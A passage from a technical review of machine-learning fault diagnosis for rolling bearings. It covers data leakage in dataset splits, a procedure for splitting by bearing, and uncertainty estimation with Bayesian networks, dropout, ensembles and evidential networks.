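| HUST (Hanoi) | 33 | 2 and 2 per class | 76.9% | 80.5% |
| Case Western | 20 | 12 and 6 damaged, 1 and 1 healthy | 74.5% | 85.1% |

A support vector machine, another established classifier, scored below the random forest on all four datasets. The random forest, the simpler method, scored highest on two of them, which a leaky test would probably have hidden.

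An average AUROC of 80% also means many false alarms. To find 90% of the outer-race faults in the Paderborn data, the network had to flag 60% of the segments without that fault, compared with about 8% in the Ottawa data. Vieira and colleagues credit the better Ottawa results to greater variety, since each bearing was recorded healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged. This also prevents the network from inferring a bearing's condition just by recognising the bearing.

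The number of bearings mattered more than the number of segments. When Vieira and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but spread it over more bearings, scores rose on the Ottawa, Paderborn and Case Western data, and the Hanoi data followed the same trend. However, the original Paderborn paper reported 98.3% accuracy with an apparently strict split by bearing, a result Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce.

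### One healthy motor

The healthy class at Case Western consists of four recordings, one per motor load, according to Case School of Engineering's *Normal Baseline Data*. All four come from one motor with one pair of healthy bearings. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) notes that any split of this class causes leakage. Vieira and colleagues therefore left healthy recordings out of their leakage test on this rig. The figures from that test, including the 94.8%, 53.9% and 78.7%, measure only how well a network distinguishes one fault from another.

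Their main test also needed healthy signals. While a damaged bearing ran at one end of the motor, a healthy one ran at the other end with its own sensor, so they trained on the healthy bearing from one end and tested on the healthy bearing from the other. This keeps the training and test bearings separate, but each set has only one healthy bearing, and its sensor may also pick up vibration from the damaged bearing.

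A missed-fault rate measured on this rig is therefore poor evidence about any other machine. Suppose a network learns to recognise the one healthy motor and calls everything else faulty. It would miss no faults and raise no false alarms on the rig, but in a plant it would raise an alarm on every healthy machine. The engineer would then have to raise the alarm threshold, and nobody knows how many faults the network would miss at the new threshold.

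A network can also learn differences in sampling rate instead of the fault. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found that the healthy recordings have 48,000 readings a second, against 12,000 in the fault recordings they used, so a segment of 1,024 readings lasts 21 milliseconds if the motor is healthy and 85 if it is faulty. They converted the healthy recordings to the lower rate. They also discovered that their "ball" and "inner-race" classes had been the same inner-race fault at two sampling rates.

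### A procedure for splitting

1. List every recording with its bearing, machine, sensor position, speed, load, sampling rate and label. Look for anything besides the fault that gives the label away. In the XJTU-SY data that Zhou, Chen and colleagues selected, two of the six classes were the only ones from their operating conditions, so a network could identify them by speed or load.

2. Assign whole bearings to training, calibration and test sets before cutting any segments. If the model is to work on machines it has never monitored, assign whole machines. Plants often don't record which bearing sat where, and Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor in that case, or preferably by groups of neighbouring sensors, since one sensor can pick up several bearings. Jachymczyk and Lalik's *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* enforces separation by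 recording. That stops segments from sharing readings across the split, but does not by itself keep each bearing on one side.

3. Calculate scaling factors and create any extra examples from the training set alone. Choose the model's settings by splitting the training bearings again, also by bearing.

4. Use the calibration bearings to adjust the confidence and set thresholds. Spare segments from the training bearings won't do, because the network is unusually accurate on them. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026), a study of remaining bearing life, tested on new bearings but drew its validation segments from the training bearings, and calls that part of its procedure optimistic.

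5. Keep one operating condition out of both training and calibration. Test new bearings under familiar conditions and under the unseen one, and report the results separately, so that an engineer can see how much the change of condition costs. It can cost a great deal: on a rig at Jiangnan University, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues' classifier was right on 41% of segments at an unseen speed, when always answering "healthy" would have scored 50%.

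6. Run the final test once, and report how many independent bearings or machines it included. *When Labels Are Scarce* reserves four Paderborn bearings for confirmation, and its software rejects them before it indexes any signals. The bearing study in *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) likewise checks whether its method carries over to independent physical units and to changed operating conditions.

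### The price of a fair split

This procedure leaves very few independent faults to test on. Vieira and colleagues used 17 Paderborn bearings, of which six were healthy, six had inner-race damage and five had outer-race damage. If three of each type go to training and one of each to calibration, the test set has two healthy bearings and three faulty ones. The three faulty bearings provide 240 recordings and many more segments, but a model that misses half of all faulty bearings would still have a one-in-eight chance of detecting all three.

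Repeating the split lets every bearing appear in the test set. Vieira and colleagues did this 100 times, and the best network's AUROC on the Paderborn data had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The repeats show how much a result depends on which bearings are in the test set, but they add no new bearings.

Each bearing set aside for calibration or testing leaves one fewer for training. An engineer can retrain on all the bearings after the test, and the resulting model may well be better. However, its confidence can differ from that of the model that passed the test, and no unused bearings remain to test the new model.

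## Uncertainty from many predictions: Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

When a network is trained on a dozen bearings, many different settings of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, classify all twelve correctly but disagree about the next one. Ordinary training returns only one of these settings, so it doesn't reveal the disagreement. Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all use several settings and average their predictions.

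### From prior to posterior

Suppose a network has only two possible settings, A and B, and an engineer considers them equally plausible before training. The training labels have a combined probability of 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B, so the updated probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the network predicts a 10% probability of a fault in a new segment under A and 70% under B, the weighted average is 30%. Ordinary training would select A, and the network would report 10%.

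A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to every possible setting. Let $w$ stand for all the weights together and $D$ for the labelled training segments. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)},\qquad P(D)=\int P(D\mid w)\,P(w)\,dw.$$

The prior $P(w)$ is the distribution over weights that the engineer assumes before training. The likelihood $P(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. The posterior $P(w\mid D)$ combines the two.

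The prior and the likelihood are easy to calculate for any one setting of the weights, but $P(D)$ is hard to calculate because it adds up their product over all settings. Trying only ten values for each of 1,000 weights would take $10^{1000}$ evaluations, and most networks have far more weights. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that the function a network computes doesn't lend itself to exact integration, so we can't use algebra to avoid these evaluations.

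### The variational approximation

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w\mid\theta)$ and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make it as close to the posterior as possible. Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and treat the weights as independent. The parameters $\theta$ are then all the means and standard deviations, twice as many numbers as an ordinary network learns.

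The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(w)-\log p(w)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over weights drawn from $q$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Measuring the divergence from the posterior seems to require the unknown $P(D)$, but substituting Bayes' rule turns $P(D)$ into a separate term:

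$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,P(w\mid D)]=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,P(w)]}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D\mid w)]}_{\text{fit}}+\log P(D).$$

Since $\log P(D)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, training can leave it out and minimise complexity minus fit. The complexity term grows as the weights' distribution moves away from the prior. The negative of the fit term is the penalty from ordinary training, summed over the segments and averaged over random draws of the weights.

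If the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that weight's complexity penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its learned distribution. The penalty is zero if the learned distribution matches the prior. Moving the mean to 0.5 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to 1.93, so this change lowers the total loss only if it reduces the penalty on the training labels by more than 1.93.

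This trade-off goes wrong if the segments aren't independent, because the fit term counts each segment as new evidence. If segments of 784 readings start every 100 readings, each reading counts almost eight times, and the weights' distributions tend to be too narrow. Segments from one bearing cause a milder form of this problem even if they share no readings.

Blundell and colleagues' training procedure, which they call Bayes by Backprop, repeats three steps:

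1. For each weight, draw a random number $\varepsilon$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set the weight to $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$.
2. Run the network with these weights on a small batch of segments and calculate the objective, including only the batch's share of the complexity term.
3. Work out how the objective changes with each weight, as in ordinary training, convert this into changes in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and update both.

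Drawing separate weights for each segment would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses one draw for the whole batch. This makes the errors correlated across segments, and a larger batch doesn't average them away. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) reduces this correlation with little extra memory. It keeps the shared draw but multiplies its random part, $\sigma\varepsilon$, by a different pattern of plus and minus signs for each example. The random part is symmetric around zero, so flipping signs leaves its distribution unchanged and the updates stay correct on average. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, two lists of 100 signs are enough to generate a pattern for all 10,000 weights.

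In Wen and colleagues' experiments with Flipout, the variance of the updates kept falling in inverse proportion to the batch size, as if each example had its own draw of the weights. Each update took about twice as much computation. Zhou and colleagues used Flipout layers in their Bayesian network for the Ottawa bearings. Flipout only makes training less noisy, so the approximation is still a set of independent bell curves.

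### Averaging the predictions

To diagnose a new segment, the trained network draws $M$ sets of weights, runs once with each, and averages the probabilities for each class $k$:

$$\bar p_k=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{m,k}$$

Here $p_{m,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ on pass $m$. Zhou and colleagues used 100 passes. A low inspection threshold requires many passes. If the fault probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an average over 10 passes has a standard error of 0.6 points, which is large relative to a 1% threshold. Averaging over 100 passes reduces the standard error to 0.2 points.

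The result also depends on whether the software averages the probabilities or the scores that go into the softmax. Suppose one pass gives a fault probability of 0.1% and another gives 5%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 2.6%, so the operator should inspect the machine. Averaging the scores and then applying the softmax gives 0.7%, and the operator would leave it running. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this choice changes both the confidence and its calibration.

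### Dropout and ensembles

Many engineers already train with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units for each training example so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. They normally turn it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on during diagnosis and averaging repeated predictions. This works on any network trained with dropout and adds no weights.

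A deep ensemble usually has about five networks trained on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order, so it can arrive at a different solution. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, these networks end up in separate regions of good weight settings, whereas dropout and the usual variational methods stay within a single region.

### Whether these methods are Bayesian

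Gal and Ghahramani called dropout Bayesian because its training objective closely resembles the variational one. They treated the network with randomly dropped units as the distribution $q$. Training with ordinary dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) then approximately minimises the divergence between $q$ and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions.

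Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues disagree in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021). They used a small regression problem with ten weights, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. Dropout allowed only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ weight settings, each a copy of the fitted weights with some set to zero. None of these settings matched the true weights, so dropout gave the true model zero probability, unlike every bell-curve approximation they tried. The dropout distribution also has several peaks whether or not the posterior does.

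The zero probability matters less than it sounds, because any finite set of networks, including an ensemble, almost certainly leaves out the exact true weights, and its averaged predictions can still be good. Le Folgoc and colleagues' more practical objection is that the user sets the dropout rate by hand, and this rate affects how much uncertainty the network reports. If the fitted value of a weight is 2 and dropout removes it 20% of the time, its standard deviation is 0.8 whether the network was trained on three bearings or 3,000. More data can change the fitted weights so that predictions vary less, but it doesn't change how often dropout removes them.

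Zhou and colleagues avoided dropout because of this dispute. Other work still uses it as a Bayesian method, including *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026), which also describes it as a kind of ensemble. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but one that doesn't explore the possible weights well enough to represent the posterior.

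There is a similar argument about ensembles. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), as summarised by Gillis and Trappenberg, argue that an ensemble may come closer to exact Bayesian prediction than a detailed description of one region of good settings does, because exact prediction averages over all the good settings and an ensemble samples several separate regions of them. However, an ensemble weights its members equally, and nothing ensures that training reaches each region as often as the posterior would require.

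Ensembles also lack an explicit prior to make their members' predictions differ where there are no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer raised this problem in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for ensembles whose members train on resampled data. They add a random network to each member that training can't change. The trainable part learns to compensate for this network on the training data, but on unfamiliar inputs the random networks still differ, so the members disagree. Pearce and colleagues (2020) instead pull each member's weights towards its own random draw from a prior.

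In the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg reviewed, mostly of image classifiers, deep ensembles consistently did better than variational networks and dropout. Their advantage shrinks when the individual members are well calibrated, and part of it comes from using several times as much computation for training.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction is spread over the classes:

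$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

It can be high because each member (a single network or pass) is unsure or because confident members contradict each other. To separate the two cases, replace the first $\bar p_k$ with the average it stands for, then subtract the mean entropy of the members:

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)=\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The right-hand side is the average divergence of the members from their shared prediction. It is zero if they all agree and positive otherwise. Total entropy is therefore the mean member entropy plus this disagreement term. Researchers commonly read the mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) worked out this division for Bayesian networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient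 and Risk-sensitive Learning*. The table applies the formula to two classes, healthy and faulty, using natural logarithms.

| Fault probability from each member | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99%, 1% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 60%, 40% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
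| 0.1% from four members, 10% from a fifth | 2.1% | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

If two ensemble members both give a fault a probability of 50%, their average prediction and total entropy are the same as if one gave 99% and the other 1%. Only the disagreement between members distinguishes the two cases. When both give 50%, the signal may be too noisy, and a better sensor or a longer recording might help. Disagreement as wide as 99% and 1% probably means that the training data lack examples that would settle the question.

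### Where the split misleads

The members can agree and still be wrong. Suppose none of the training bearings had a broken cage, and a broken cage produces vibration that resembles a healthy bearing's. Every member may then give a fault probability of 1%, so the disagreement is zero and the total entropy is 0.056, the same as for a healthy bearing. Starting the members from different random weights doesn't add the missing recordings. Giving them different information can help, as in *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Decision Fusion of Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, which trains a separate network for each of two sensors and combines their predictions.

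Entropy also gives little weight to the cases that matter most for missed faults. If four members give a fault probability of 0.1% and a fifth gives 10%, the average of 2.1% is above a 1% inspection threshold, but the total entropy is only 0.101. A segment to which every member assigns 90% inner-race fault and 10% outer-race fault has an entropy of 0.325, more than three times as much, even though that machine will be opened whichever fault it has. An engineer worried about missed faults should therefore check the averaged fault probability before any entropy score.

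Measured disagreement can be low even when the members predict different classes. If one member gives a fault a 60% probability and another gives it 40%, their diagnoses are opposite, but their disagreement is only 0.020. Wimmer and colleagues identified this weakness in 2023. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it and review alternative measures that compare the members in pairs. One of these measures can become extremely large if a single member gives a class a probability near zero.

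The two parts also tend to rise together, because the softmax links them. Suppose two members assign fault probabilities of 98.2% and 99.8% (log-odds of 4 and 6) to a clear segment. The mean member entropy is 0.054 and the disagreement is 0.003. Noise then hides some of the impacts and lowers both log-odds by 5, to −1 and 1, so the probabilities become 27% and 73%. The gap between the log-odds is unchanged, but the mean member entropy has risen to 0.582 and the disagreement to 0.111. An increase in disagreement therefore does not prove that the machine has a new kind of fault.

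A high mean member entropy also does not show that more data would be useless. Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives*, added noise to the test signals for a Bayesian gearbox network. Total uncertainty rose with the noise, and most of it counted as aleatoric. But loud noise can also be unfamiliar to the network, in which case training on noisier recordings might reduce the uncertainty.

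Both parts depend on how good the approximation is. For example, two weights might each have a standard deviation of 1 in the true posterior, with a correlation of −0.99. The training data then fix their sum closely but leave their difference almost free. The closest pair of independent bell curves, by the divergence that training minimises, has standard deviations of only 0.14, which makes the difference look ten times more certain than it is. If predictions on familiar segments depend mainly on the sum, testing on those segments won't reveal the error, but it will appear when the prediction for an unfamiliar segment depends on the difference. Le Folgoc and colleagues also note that independent bell curves tend to understate uncertainty because they ignore such correlations.

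The prior matters most for weights that the training data barely constrain, since these stay close to it. Zhou and colleagues use a prior with a standard deviation of 1, while *Collaborative and trustworthy fault diagnosis for mechanical systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.05. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method whose prior mixes two bell curves, with default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the best width depends partly on the network's design, but an engineer's knowledge of bearings is little help in choosing a width.

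### Two machinery designs from 2025

Xu and colleagues' network for gearboxes and other rotating machinery has three Bayesian branches. Each receives the same vibration signal, smoothed to a different degree, and makes repeated predictions with new random draws each time. The software combines the three diagnoses based on how much each branch's repeated predictions disagree with one another. "Hard voting" adopts the diagnosis of the branch with the least disagreement. "Soft voting" uses all three diagnoses but gives more weight to branches with less disagreement. In a third option, a separate probability model learns from the training data how to combine the branches' diagnoses and disagreement scores.

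Hard voting is risky when the main concern is missed faults, because it uses only the diagnosis of the branch whose passes agree most. If one branch classifies a faulty machine as healthy with a disagreement of 0.01 and the other two detect the fault with disagreements of 0.05 and 0.06, the system reports a healthy machine. Soft voting would still include the two fault diagnoses in the calculation.

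The system also compares the disagreement with a threshold based on historical fault records. If the disagreement is higher, a second model that covers other faults diagnoses the segment instead. This can reduce how many cases people must review, but a fault missed with low disagreement never reaches the second model. Xu and colleagues tested the design on wind turbine gearbox recordings, among other data, training on the first two days and testing on days three to ten. This split tests whether the model still works as the data drift over time, but doesn't test it on new machines.

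*UBMF* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a prior from many diagnostic tasks. Each task has its own weights, but all of them share the prior, so a new task with only a few examples of a fault can start from what the earlier tasks had in common rather than from an arbitrary bell curve. Blundell and colleagues had found that adjusting the prior during training made results worse, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights. However, their experiments fitted a single task, so the prior had no other tasks to learn from. *UBMF* also uses uncertainty to discard unreliable samples. This needs care because a rare fault can look like an unreliable sample.

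### What each method costs

The table compares the methods with one ordinary network, using Gillis and Trappenberg's estimates for training and prediction. $S$ is the number of random passes the engineer chooses.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Passes per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 2 | 2 | $S$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | $S$ |
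| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Training usually takes place on a large computer, so memory and the number of passes matter more than training for a small device mounted beside the sensor. A network with 100,000 weights at four bytes each needs 0.4 megabytes. Dropout adds nothing to that, while a variational network needs 0.8 megabytes and an ensemble of five needs 2 megabytes. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (2023), a hardware design for Bayesian networks, cites dropout's low memory use as an advantage. A variational network also needs a new random number for every weight on every pass, or 10 million for 100 passes, while dropout needs only one per unit on each pass.

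An ensemble takes less time to run than dropout. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, five networks take 50 milliseconds and 100 dropout passes take a second. A Case Western segment of 1,024 readings lasts 85 milliseconds, so only the ensemble could analyse every segment as it arrives. Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that dropout passes can run in parallel, which would remove the delay, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a device with limited resources may not be able to do this. Many machines don't need continuous diagnosis, and a device that checks one segment a minute has time for 100 passes. Those passes still use about 20 times as much energy as the ensemble's five, which matters if the device runs on a battery.

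Applying dropout only before the last layer saves time because the device runs the slow earlier layers once and repeats only the final step. Gillis and Trappenberg report that this improves on a single softmax but recovers only part of the benefit of an ensemble or of dropout throughout the network, because it treats the features as certain. BatchEnsemble needs less storage than a full ensemble because it keeps one full set of weights and a few short lists of multipliers for each member, but a 2026 study that Gillis and Trappenberg cite found that its members made nearly identical predictions.

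For a device with a few megabytes to spare, a small ensemble is a better choice than dropout because ensembles have done well in benchmarks. If memory is tight and a diagnosis can take a second, dropout is more practical. A plant with a network connection can also run a single model on the device and send segments to an ensemble on a server. It should send some of the confident "healthy" results as well as the doubtful ones, since the single model may give a confident "healthy" result for a faulty machine. A device with too little memory for an ensemble and too little time for repeated passes needs a method that estimates uncertainty in one pass, such as an evidential network.

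## Uncertainty from one prediction: evidential networks

An evidential network estimates uncertainty in a single pass from the evidence it outputs for each class. How the evidence divides among the classes determines their probabilities, and researchers treat the total evidence as a sign of how familiar the input is.

### Belief, ignorance and evidence

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method for image classifiers. It is based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which a person can assign belief to a set of possibilities as well as to a single one. Suppose a bearing is healthy or has an inner-race, outer-race or ball fault. A technician who hears grinding but can't locate the damage might assign a belief of 0.7 to the set of three faults and the other 0.3 to the set of all four conditions.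 The 0.3 represents "I don't know", because the full set rules nothing out. Assigning 0.25 to each condition would be a stronger claim, that each accounts for a quarter of the bearings that sound like this one.

Sensoy and colleagues use a version of subjective logic, a formal system based on this theory, that allows belief only in single classes and in the full set. (The technician's belief in "some fault or other" has no place in it.) If a network outputs $e_k\ge0$ units of evidence for each of $K$ classes, the belief $b_k$ in each class and the unassigned remainder $u$ are

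$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1).$$

The beliefs and the vacuity $u$ add up to 1. Without any evidence, $S$ equals $K$ and the vacuity is 1. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues with ten classes, the belief in one class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2, so $S=10/0.2=50$ and the class has $0.8 \times 50=40$ units of evidence.

Each such set of beliefs corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one parameter per class, $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, and its density at the list $p_1,\dots,p_K$ is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$. If there is no evidence, every parameter is 1 and every list of probabilities is equally plausible. The network reports the average of the distribution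 as its class probabilities:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k)=\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}.$$

With four classes, the parameters (2, 2, 2, 2) and (50, 50, 50, 50) both give each class a probability of 25%. A softmax would output these same probabilities in both cases. However, the standard deviation of each probability is 14 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second, and the vacuity is 50% in the first and 2% in the second.

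The evidence acts like a count of past examples, so 40 units for an inner-race fault have the same effect on the distribution as 40 earlier observations of that fault. The network outputs this number without counting any examples, and the training loss determines how large it becomes.

### Training on evidence

An evidential network replaces the softmax with a function that never returns a negative number. Sensoy and colleagues suggest ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that if all the scores for a training segment are negative, small changes to the weights leave the evidence at zero, so the network learns nothing from that segment. The evidence for a rare fault could stay at zero this way. Softplus, a smooth alternative, always returns a positive number, so the network still gets at least a weak training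 signal.

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. For a segment whose true class is $y$, they are:

- the log loss of the averaged prediction, $-\log\hat p_y=\log S-\log\alpha_y$;
- the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, $\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_y)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers;
- the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, $\sum_k(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

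They chose the squared error because both log losses produced excessive belief and less stable results in their experiments. Zhou, Chen and colleagues nevertheless used the log loss of the averaged prediction for their bearing network. The network arranges the 784 readings of a segment in a 28-by-28 grid so that a VGG image classifier can process them.

None of the three losses does enough to remove evidence for wrong classes, since a prediction can be correct as long as the true class has the most evidence. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty. They set the true class's parameter to 1, which removes its evidence, and measure how far the remaining distribution is from one with no evidence at all:

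$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\right],\qquad \tilde\alpha_y=1,\quad \tilde\alpha_k=\alpha_k\text{ for }k\ne y.$$

With ten classes, five units of evidence for a single wrong class add 2.76 to the loss at full weight, while evidence for the true class adds nothing.

The weight $\lambda_t$ rises by a tenth with each pass through the training data until it reaches 1 on the tenth pass. Early in training the network is often wrong, and a full penalty could push it to output no evidence for any class before it has learned to tell them apart. Zhou, Chen and colleagues use the same penalty and schedule.

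### One published prediction

Zhou, Chen and colleagues give the outputs for several segments from a Case Western bearing with a ball fault 0.014 inches across, to which they had added noise. For one segment, the correct class has a probability of 0.9486 and the vacuity is 5.52%. From these two figures we can recover the evidence. With ten classes,

$$S=\frac{10}{0.0552}\approx181,\qquad \alpha_{\text{ball}}=0.9486\times181.2\approx171.8,$$

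so the network output about 171 units of evidence for this fault. All ten classes together have $181.2-10=171.2$ units, which leaves only about 0.3 for the other nine.

The two published figures are almost the same information. To see why, write the probability of a class as its belief plus an equal share of the unassigned remainder, $\hat p_k=b_k+u/K$. The belief in one class can't exceed $1-u$, so

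$$\hat p_{\text{top}}\le 1-u+\frac{u}{K}=1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,u.$$

A vacuity of 5.52% therefore limits the highest probability to $1-0.9\times0.0552=0.950$, and the network's output was 0.949. In a second example from the same study, the probability is 0.9416 and the limit is 0.945. The probability equals the limit if all the evidence is for one class. The vacuity is then $(1-\hat p_{\text{top}})\,K/(K-1)$, so it gives almost no information beyond the probability itself.

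The same limit applies to uncertain predictions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues report a vacuity of 78% for a segment that the network misclassified. With vacuity that high, the highest class probability must have been below 30%, so an engineer who looked only at the probability would already have distrusted the prediction.

Vacuity can differ between two predictions with the same top probability. If two faults have 85 units of evidence each and the other eight classes have none, the top probability is 48% and the vacuity is 5.6%. If a single fault has about 7 units and the rest have none, the top probability is again 48%, but the vacuity is 58%. The first pattern suggests two faults with similar signals, and the second suggests an unfamiliar input. In both examples, the vacuity can also be computed from the full list of probabilities. A class without evidence has a parameter of exactly 1 and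 a probability of $1/S$, so the vacuity is $K$ times the smallest probability.

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in practice. The researchers trained several versions of one network to recognise 30 spoken words. For each version, they withheld the most uncertain answers until 99.9% of the remaining answers were correct. The table shows the percentage of all recordings that each version still answered correctly, with uncertainty measured by predictive entropy or by vacuity.

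| Training | Withholding by entropy | Withholding by vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with the wrong-class penalty | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential, averaged log loss, no penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Evidential, averaged log loss, with penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Evidential, averaged squared error, with penalty | 80.9% | 80.9% |

Without the penalty, vacuity predicted errors much less well than entropy. In the evidential networks with the penalty, the two did equally well, probably because the penalty removes most of the evidence for wrong classes, which ties vacuity to the probabilities. Vacuity did not beat entropy in any version, and the ordinary softmax answered the most recordings. Results varied by several percentage points between runs, so the smaller gaps mean little. Hayta and colleagues tested only familiar kinds of recording, so their results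 don't show whether vacuity is better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

### When ignorance looks like health

Vacuity becomes more useful once an engineer corrects the probabilities for how rare faults are. One of the ten Case Western classes in this study is healthy and nine are faulty, so a network that finds no evidence gives a 90% probability of a fault, which errs on the side of caution. But if one machine in 1,000 is faulty, the usual correction for class proportions turns the same output into a 99.9% probability of "healthy".

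Subjective logic gives the same result if the engineer includes the real class proportions from the start. The general formula is $\hat p_k=b_k+u\,a_k$, where the base rate $a_k$ is the share of the unassigned remainder $u$ that goes to class $k$. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) sets every base rate to $1/K$, so all classes are equally probable when nothing is known. If the base rate for "healthy" is 0.999 instead, a segment with no evidence gets a 99.9% probability of being healthy.

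That would be a reasonable answer if the input carried no information about the machine, but an unfamiliar signal may itself be a symptom, such as the first recording of a broken cage. The corrected probability does not show that the signal is unfamiliar, so an operator also needs the vacuity or the uncorrected probabilities.

### What determines the total

If vacuity measures a lack of data, it should fall as the training set grows. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) proposes a way to check this. In principle, one would collect many new training sets of the same size and train a new network on each. The spread of the networks' predictions for a given input would show how much the prediction depends on which data were collected. For a bearing classifier, each new set would come from new bearings.

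Jürgens and colleagues did this 100 times in a simulation with one input and two classes, using training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The uncertainty of the evidential networks differed substantially from the spread of the retrained ones, especially for inputs outside the range of the training data. Changing the weight of the penalty had little effect on this difference.

The cause depends on the loss. Suppose the network can't tell certain segments apart, and 99% of them come from healthy machines and 1% from faulty ones. The next table gives the Dirichlet parameters that minimise each loss for these segments, assuming two classes, unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum.

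| Loss | Penalty | Parameters (healthy, faulty) | Fault probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the averaged prediction | none | (99, 1), (990, 10) or any larger pair in the same ratio | 1% | 2%, 0.2% or less |
| Log loss averaged over the Dirichlet | none | in the ratio 99 to 1, growing without limit | 1% | tends to 0 |
| Log loss averaged over the Dirichlet | on all evidence, weight 0.01 | (100, 2) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
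| Log loss of the averaged prediction | on wrong-class evidence, weight 1 | (49.5, 1) | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The first row shows the problem that Jürgens and colleagues identified for losses on the averaged prediction, such as the one Zhou, Chen and colleagues used. Multiplying both parameters by ten changes neither the average nor the loss. Because the loss doesn't depend on the parameters' total, the total a network learns depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting weights. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples with a loss of this kind, the parameters varied widely from run to run.

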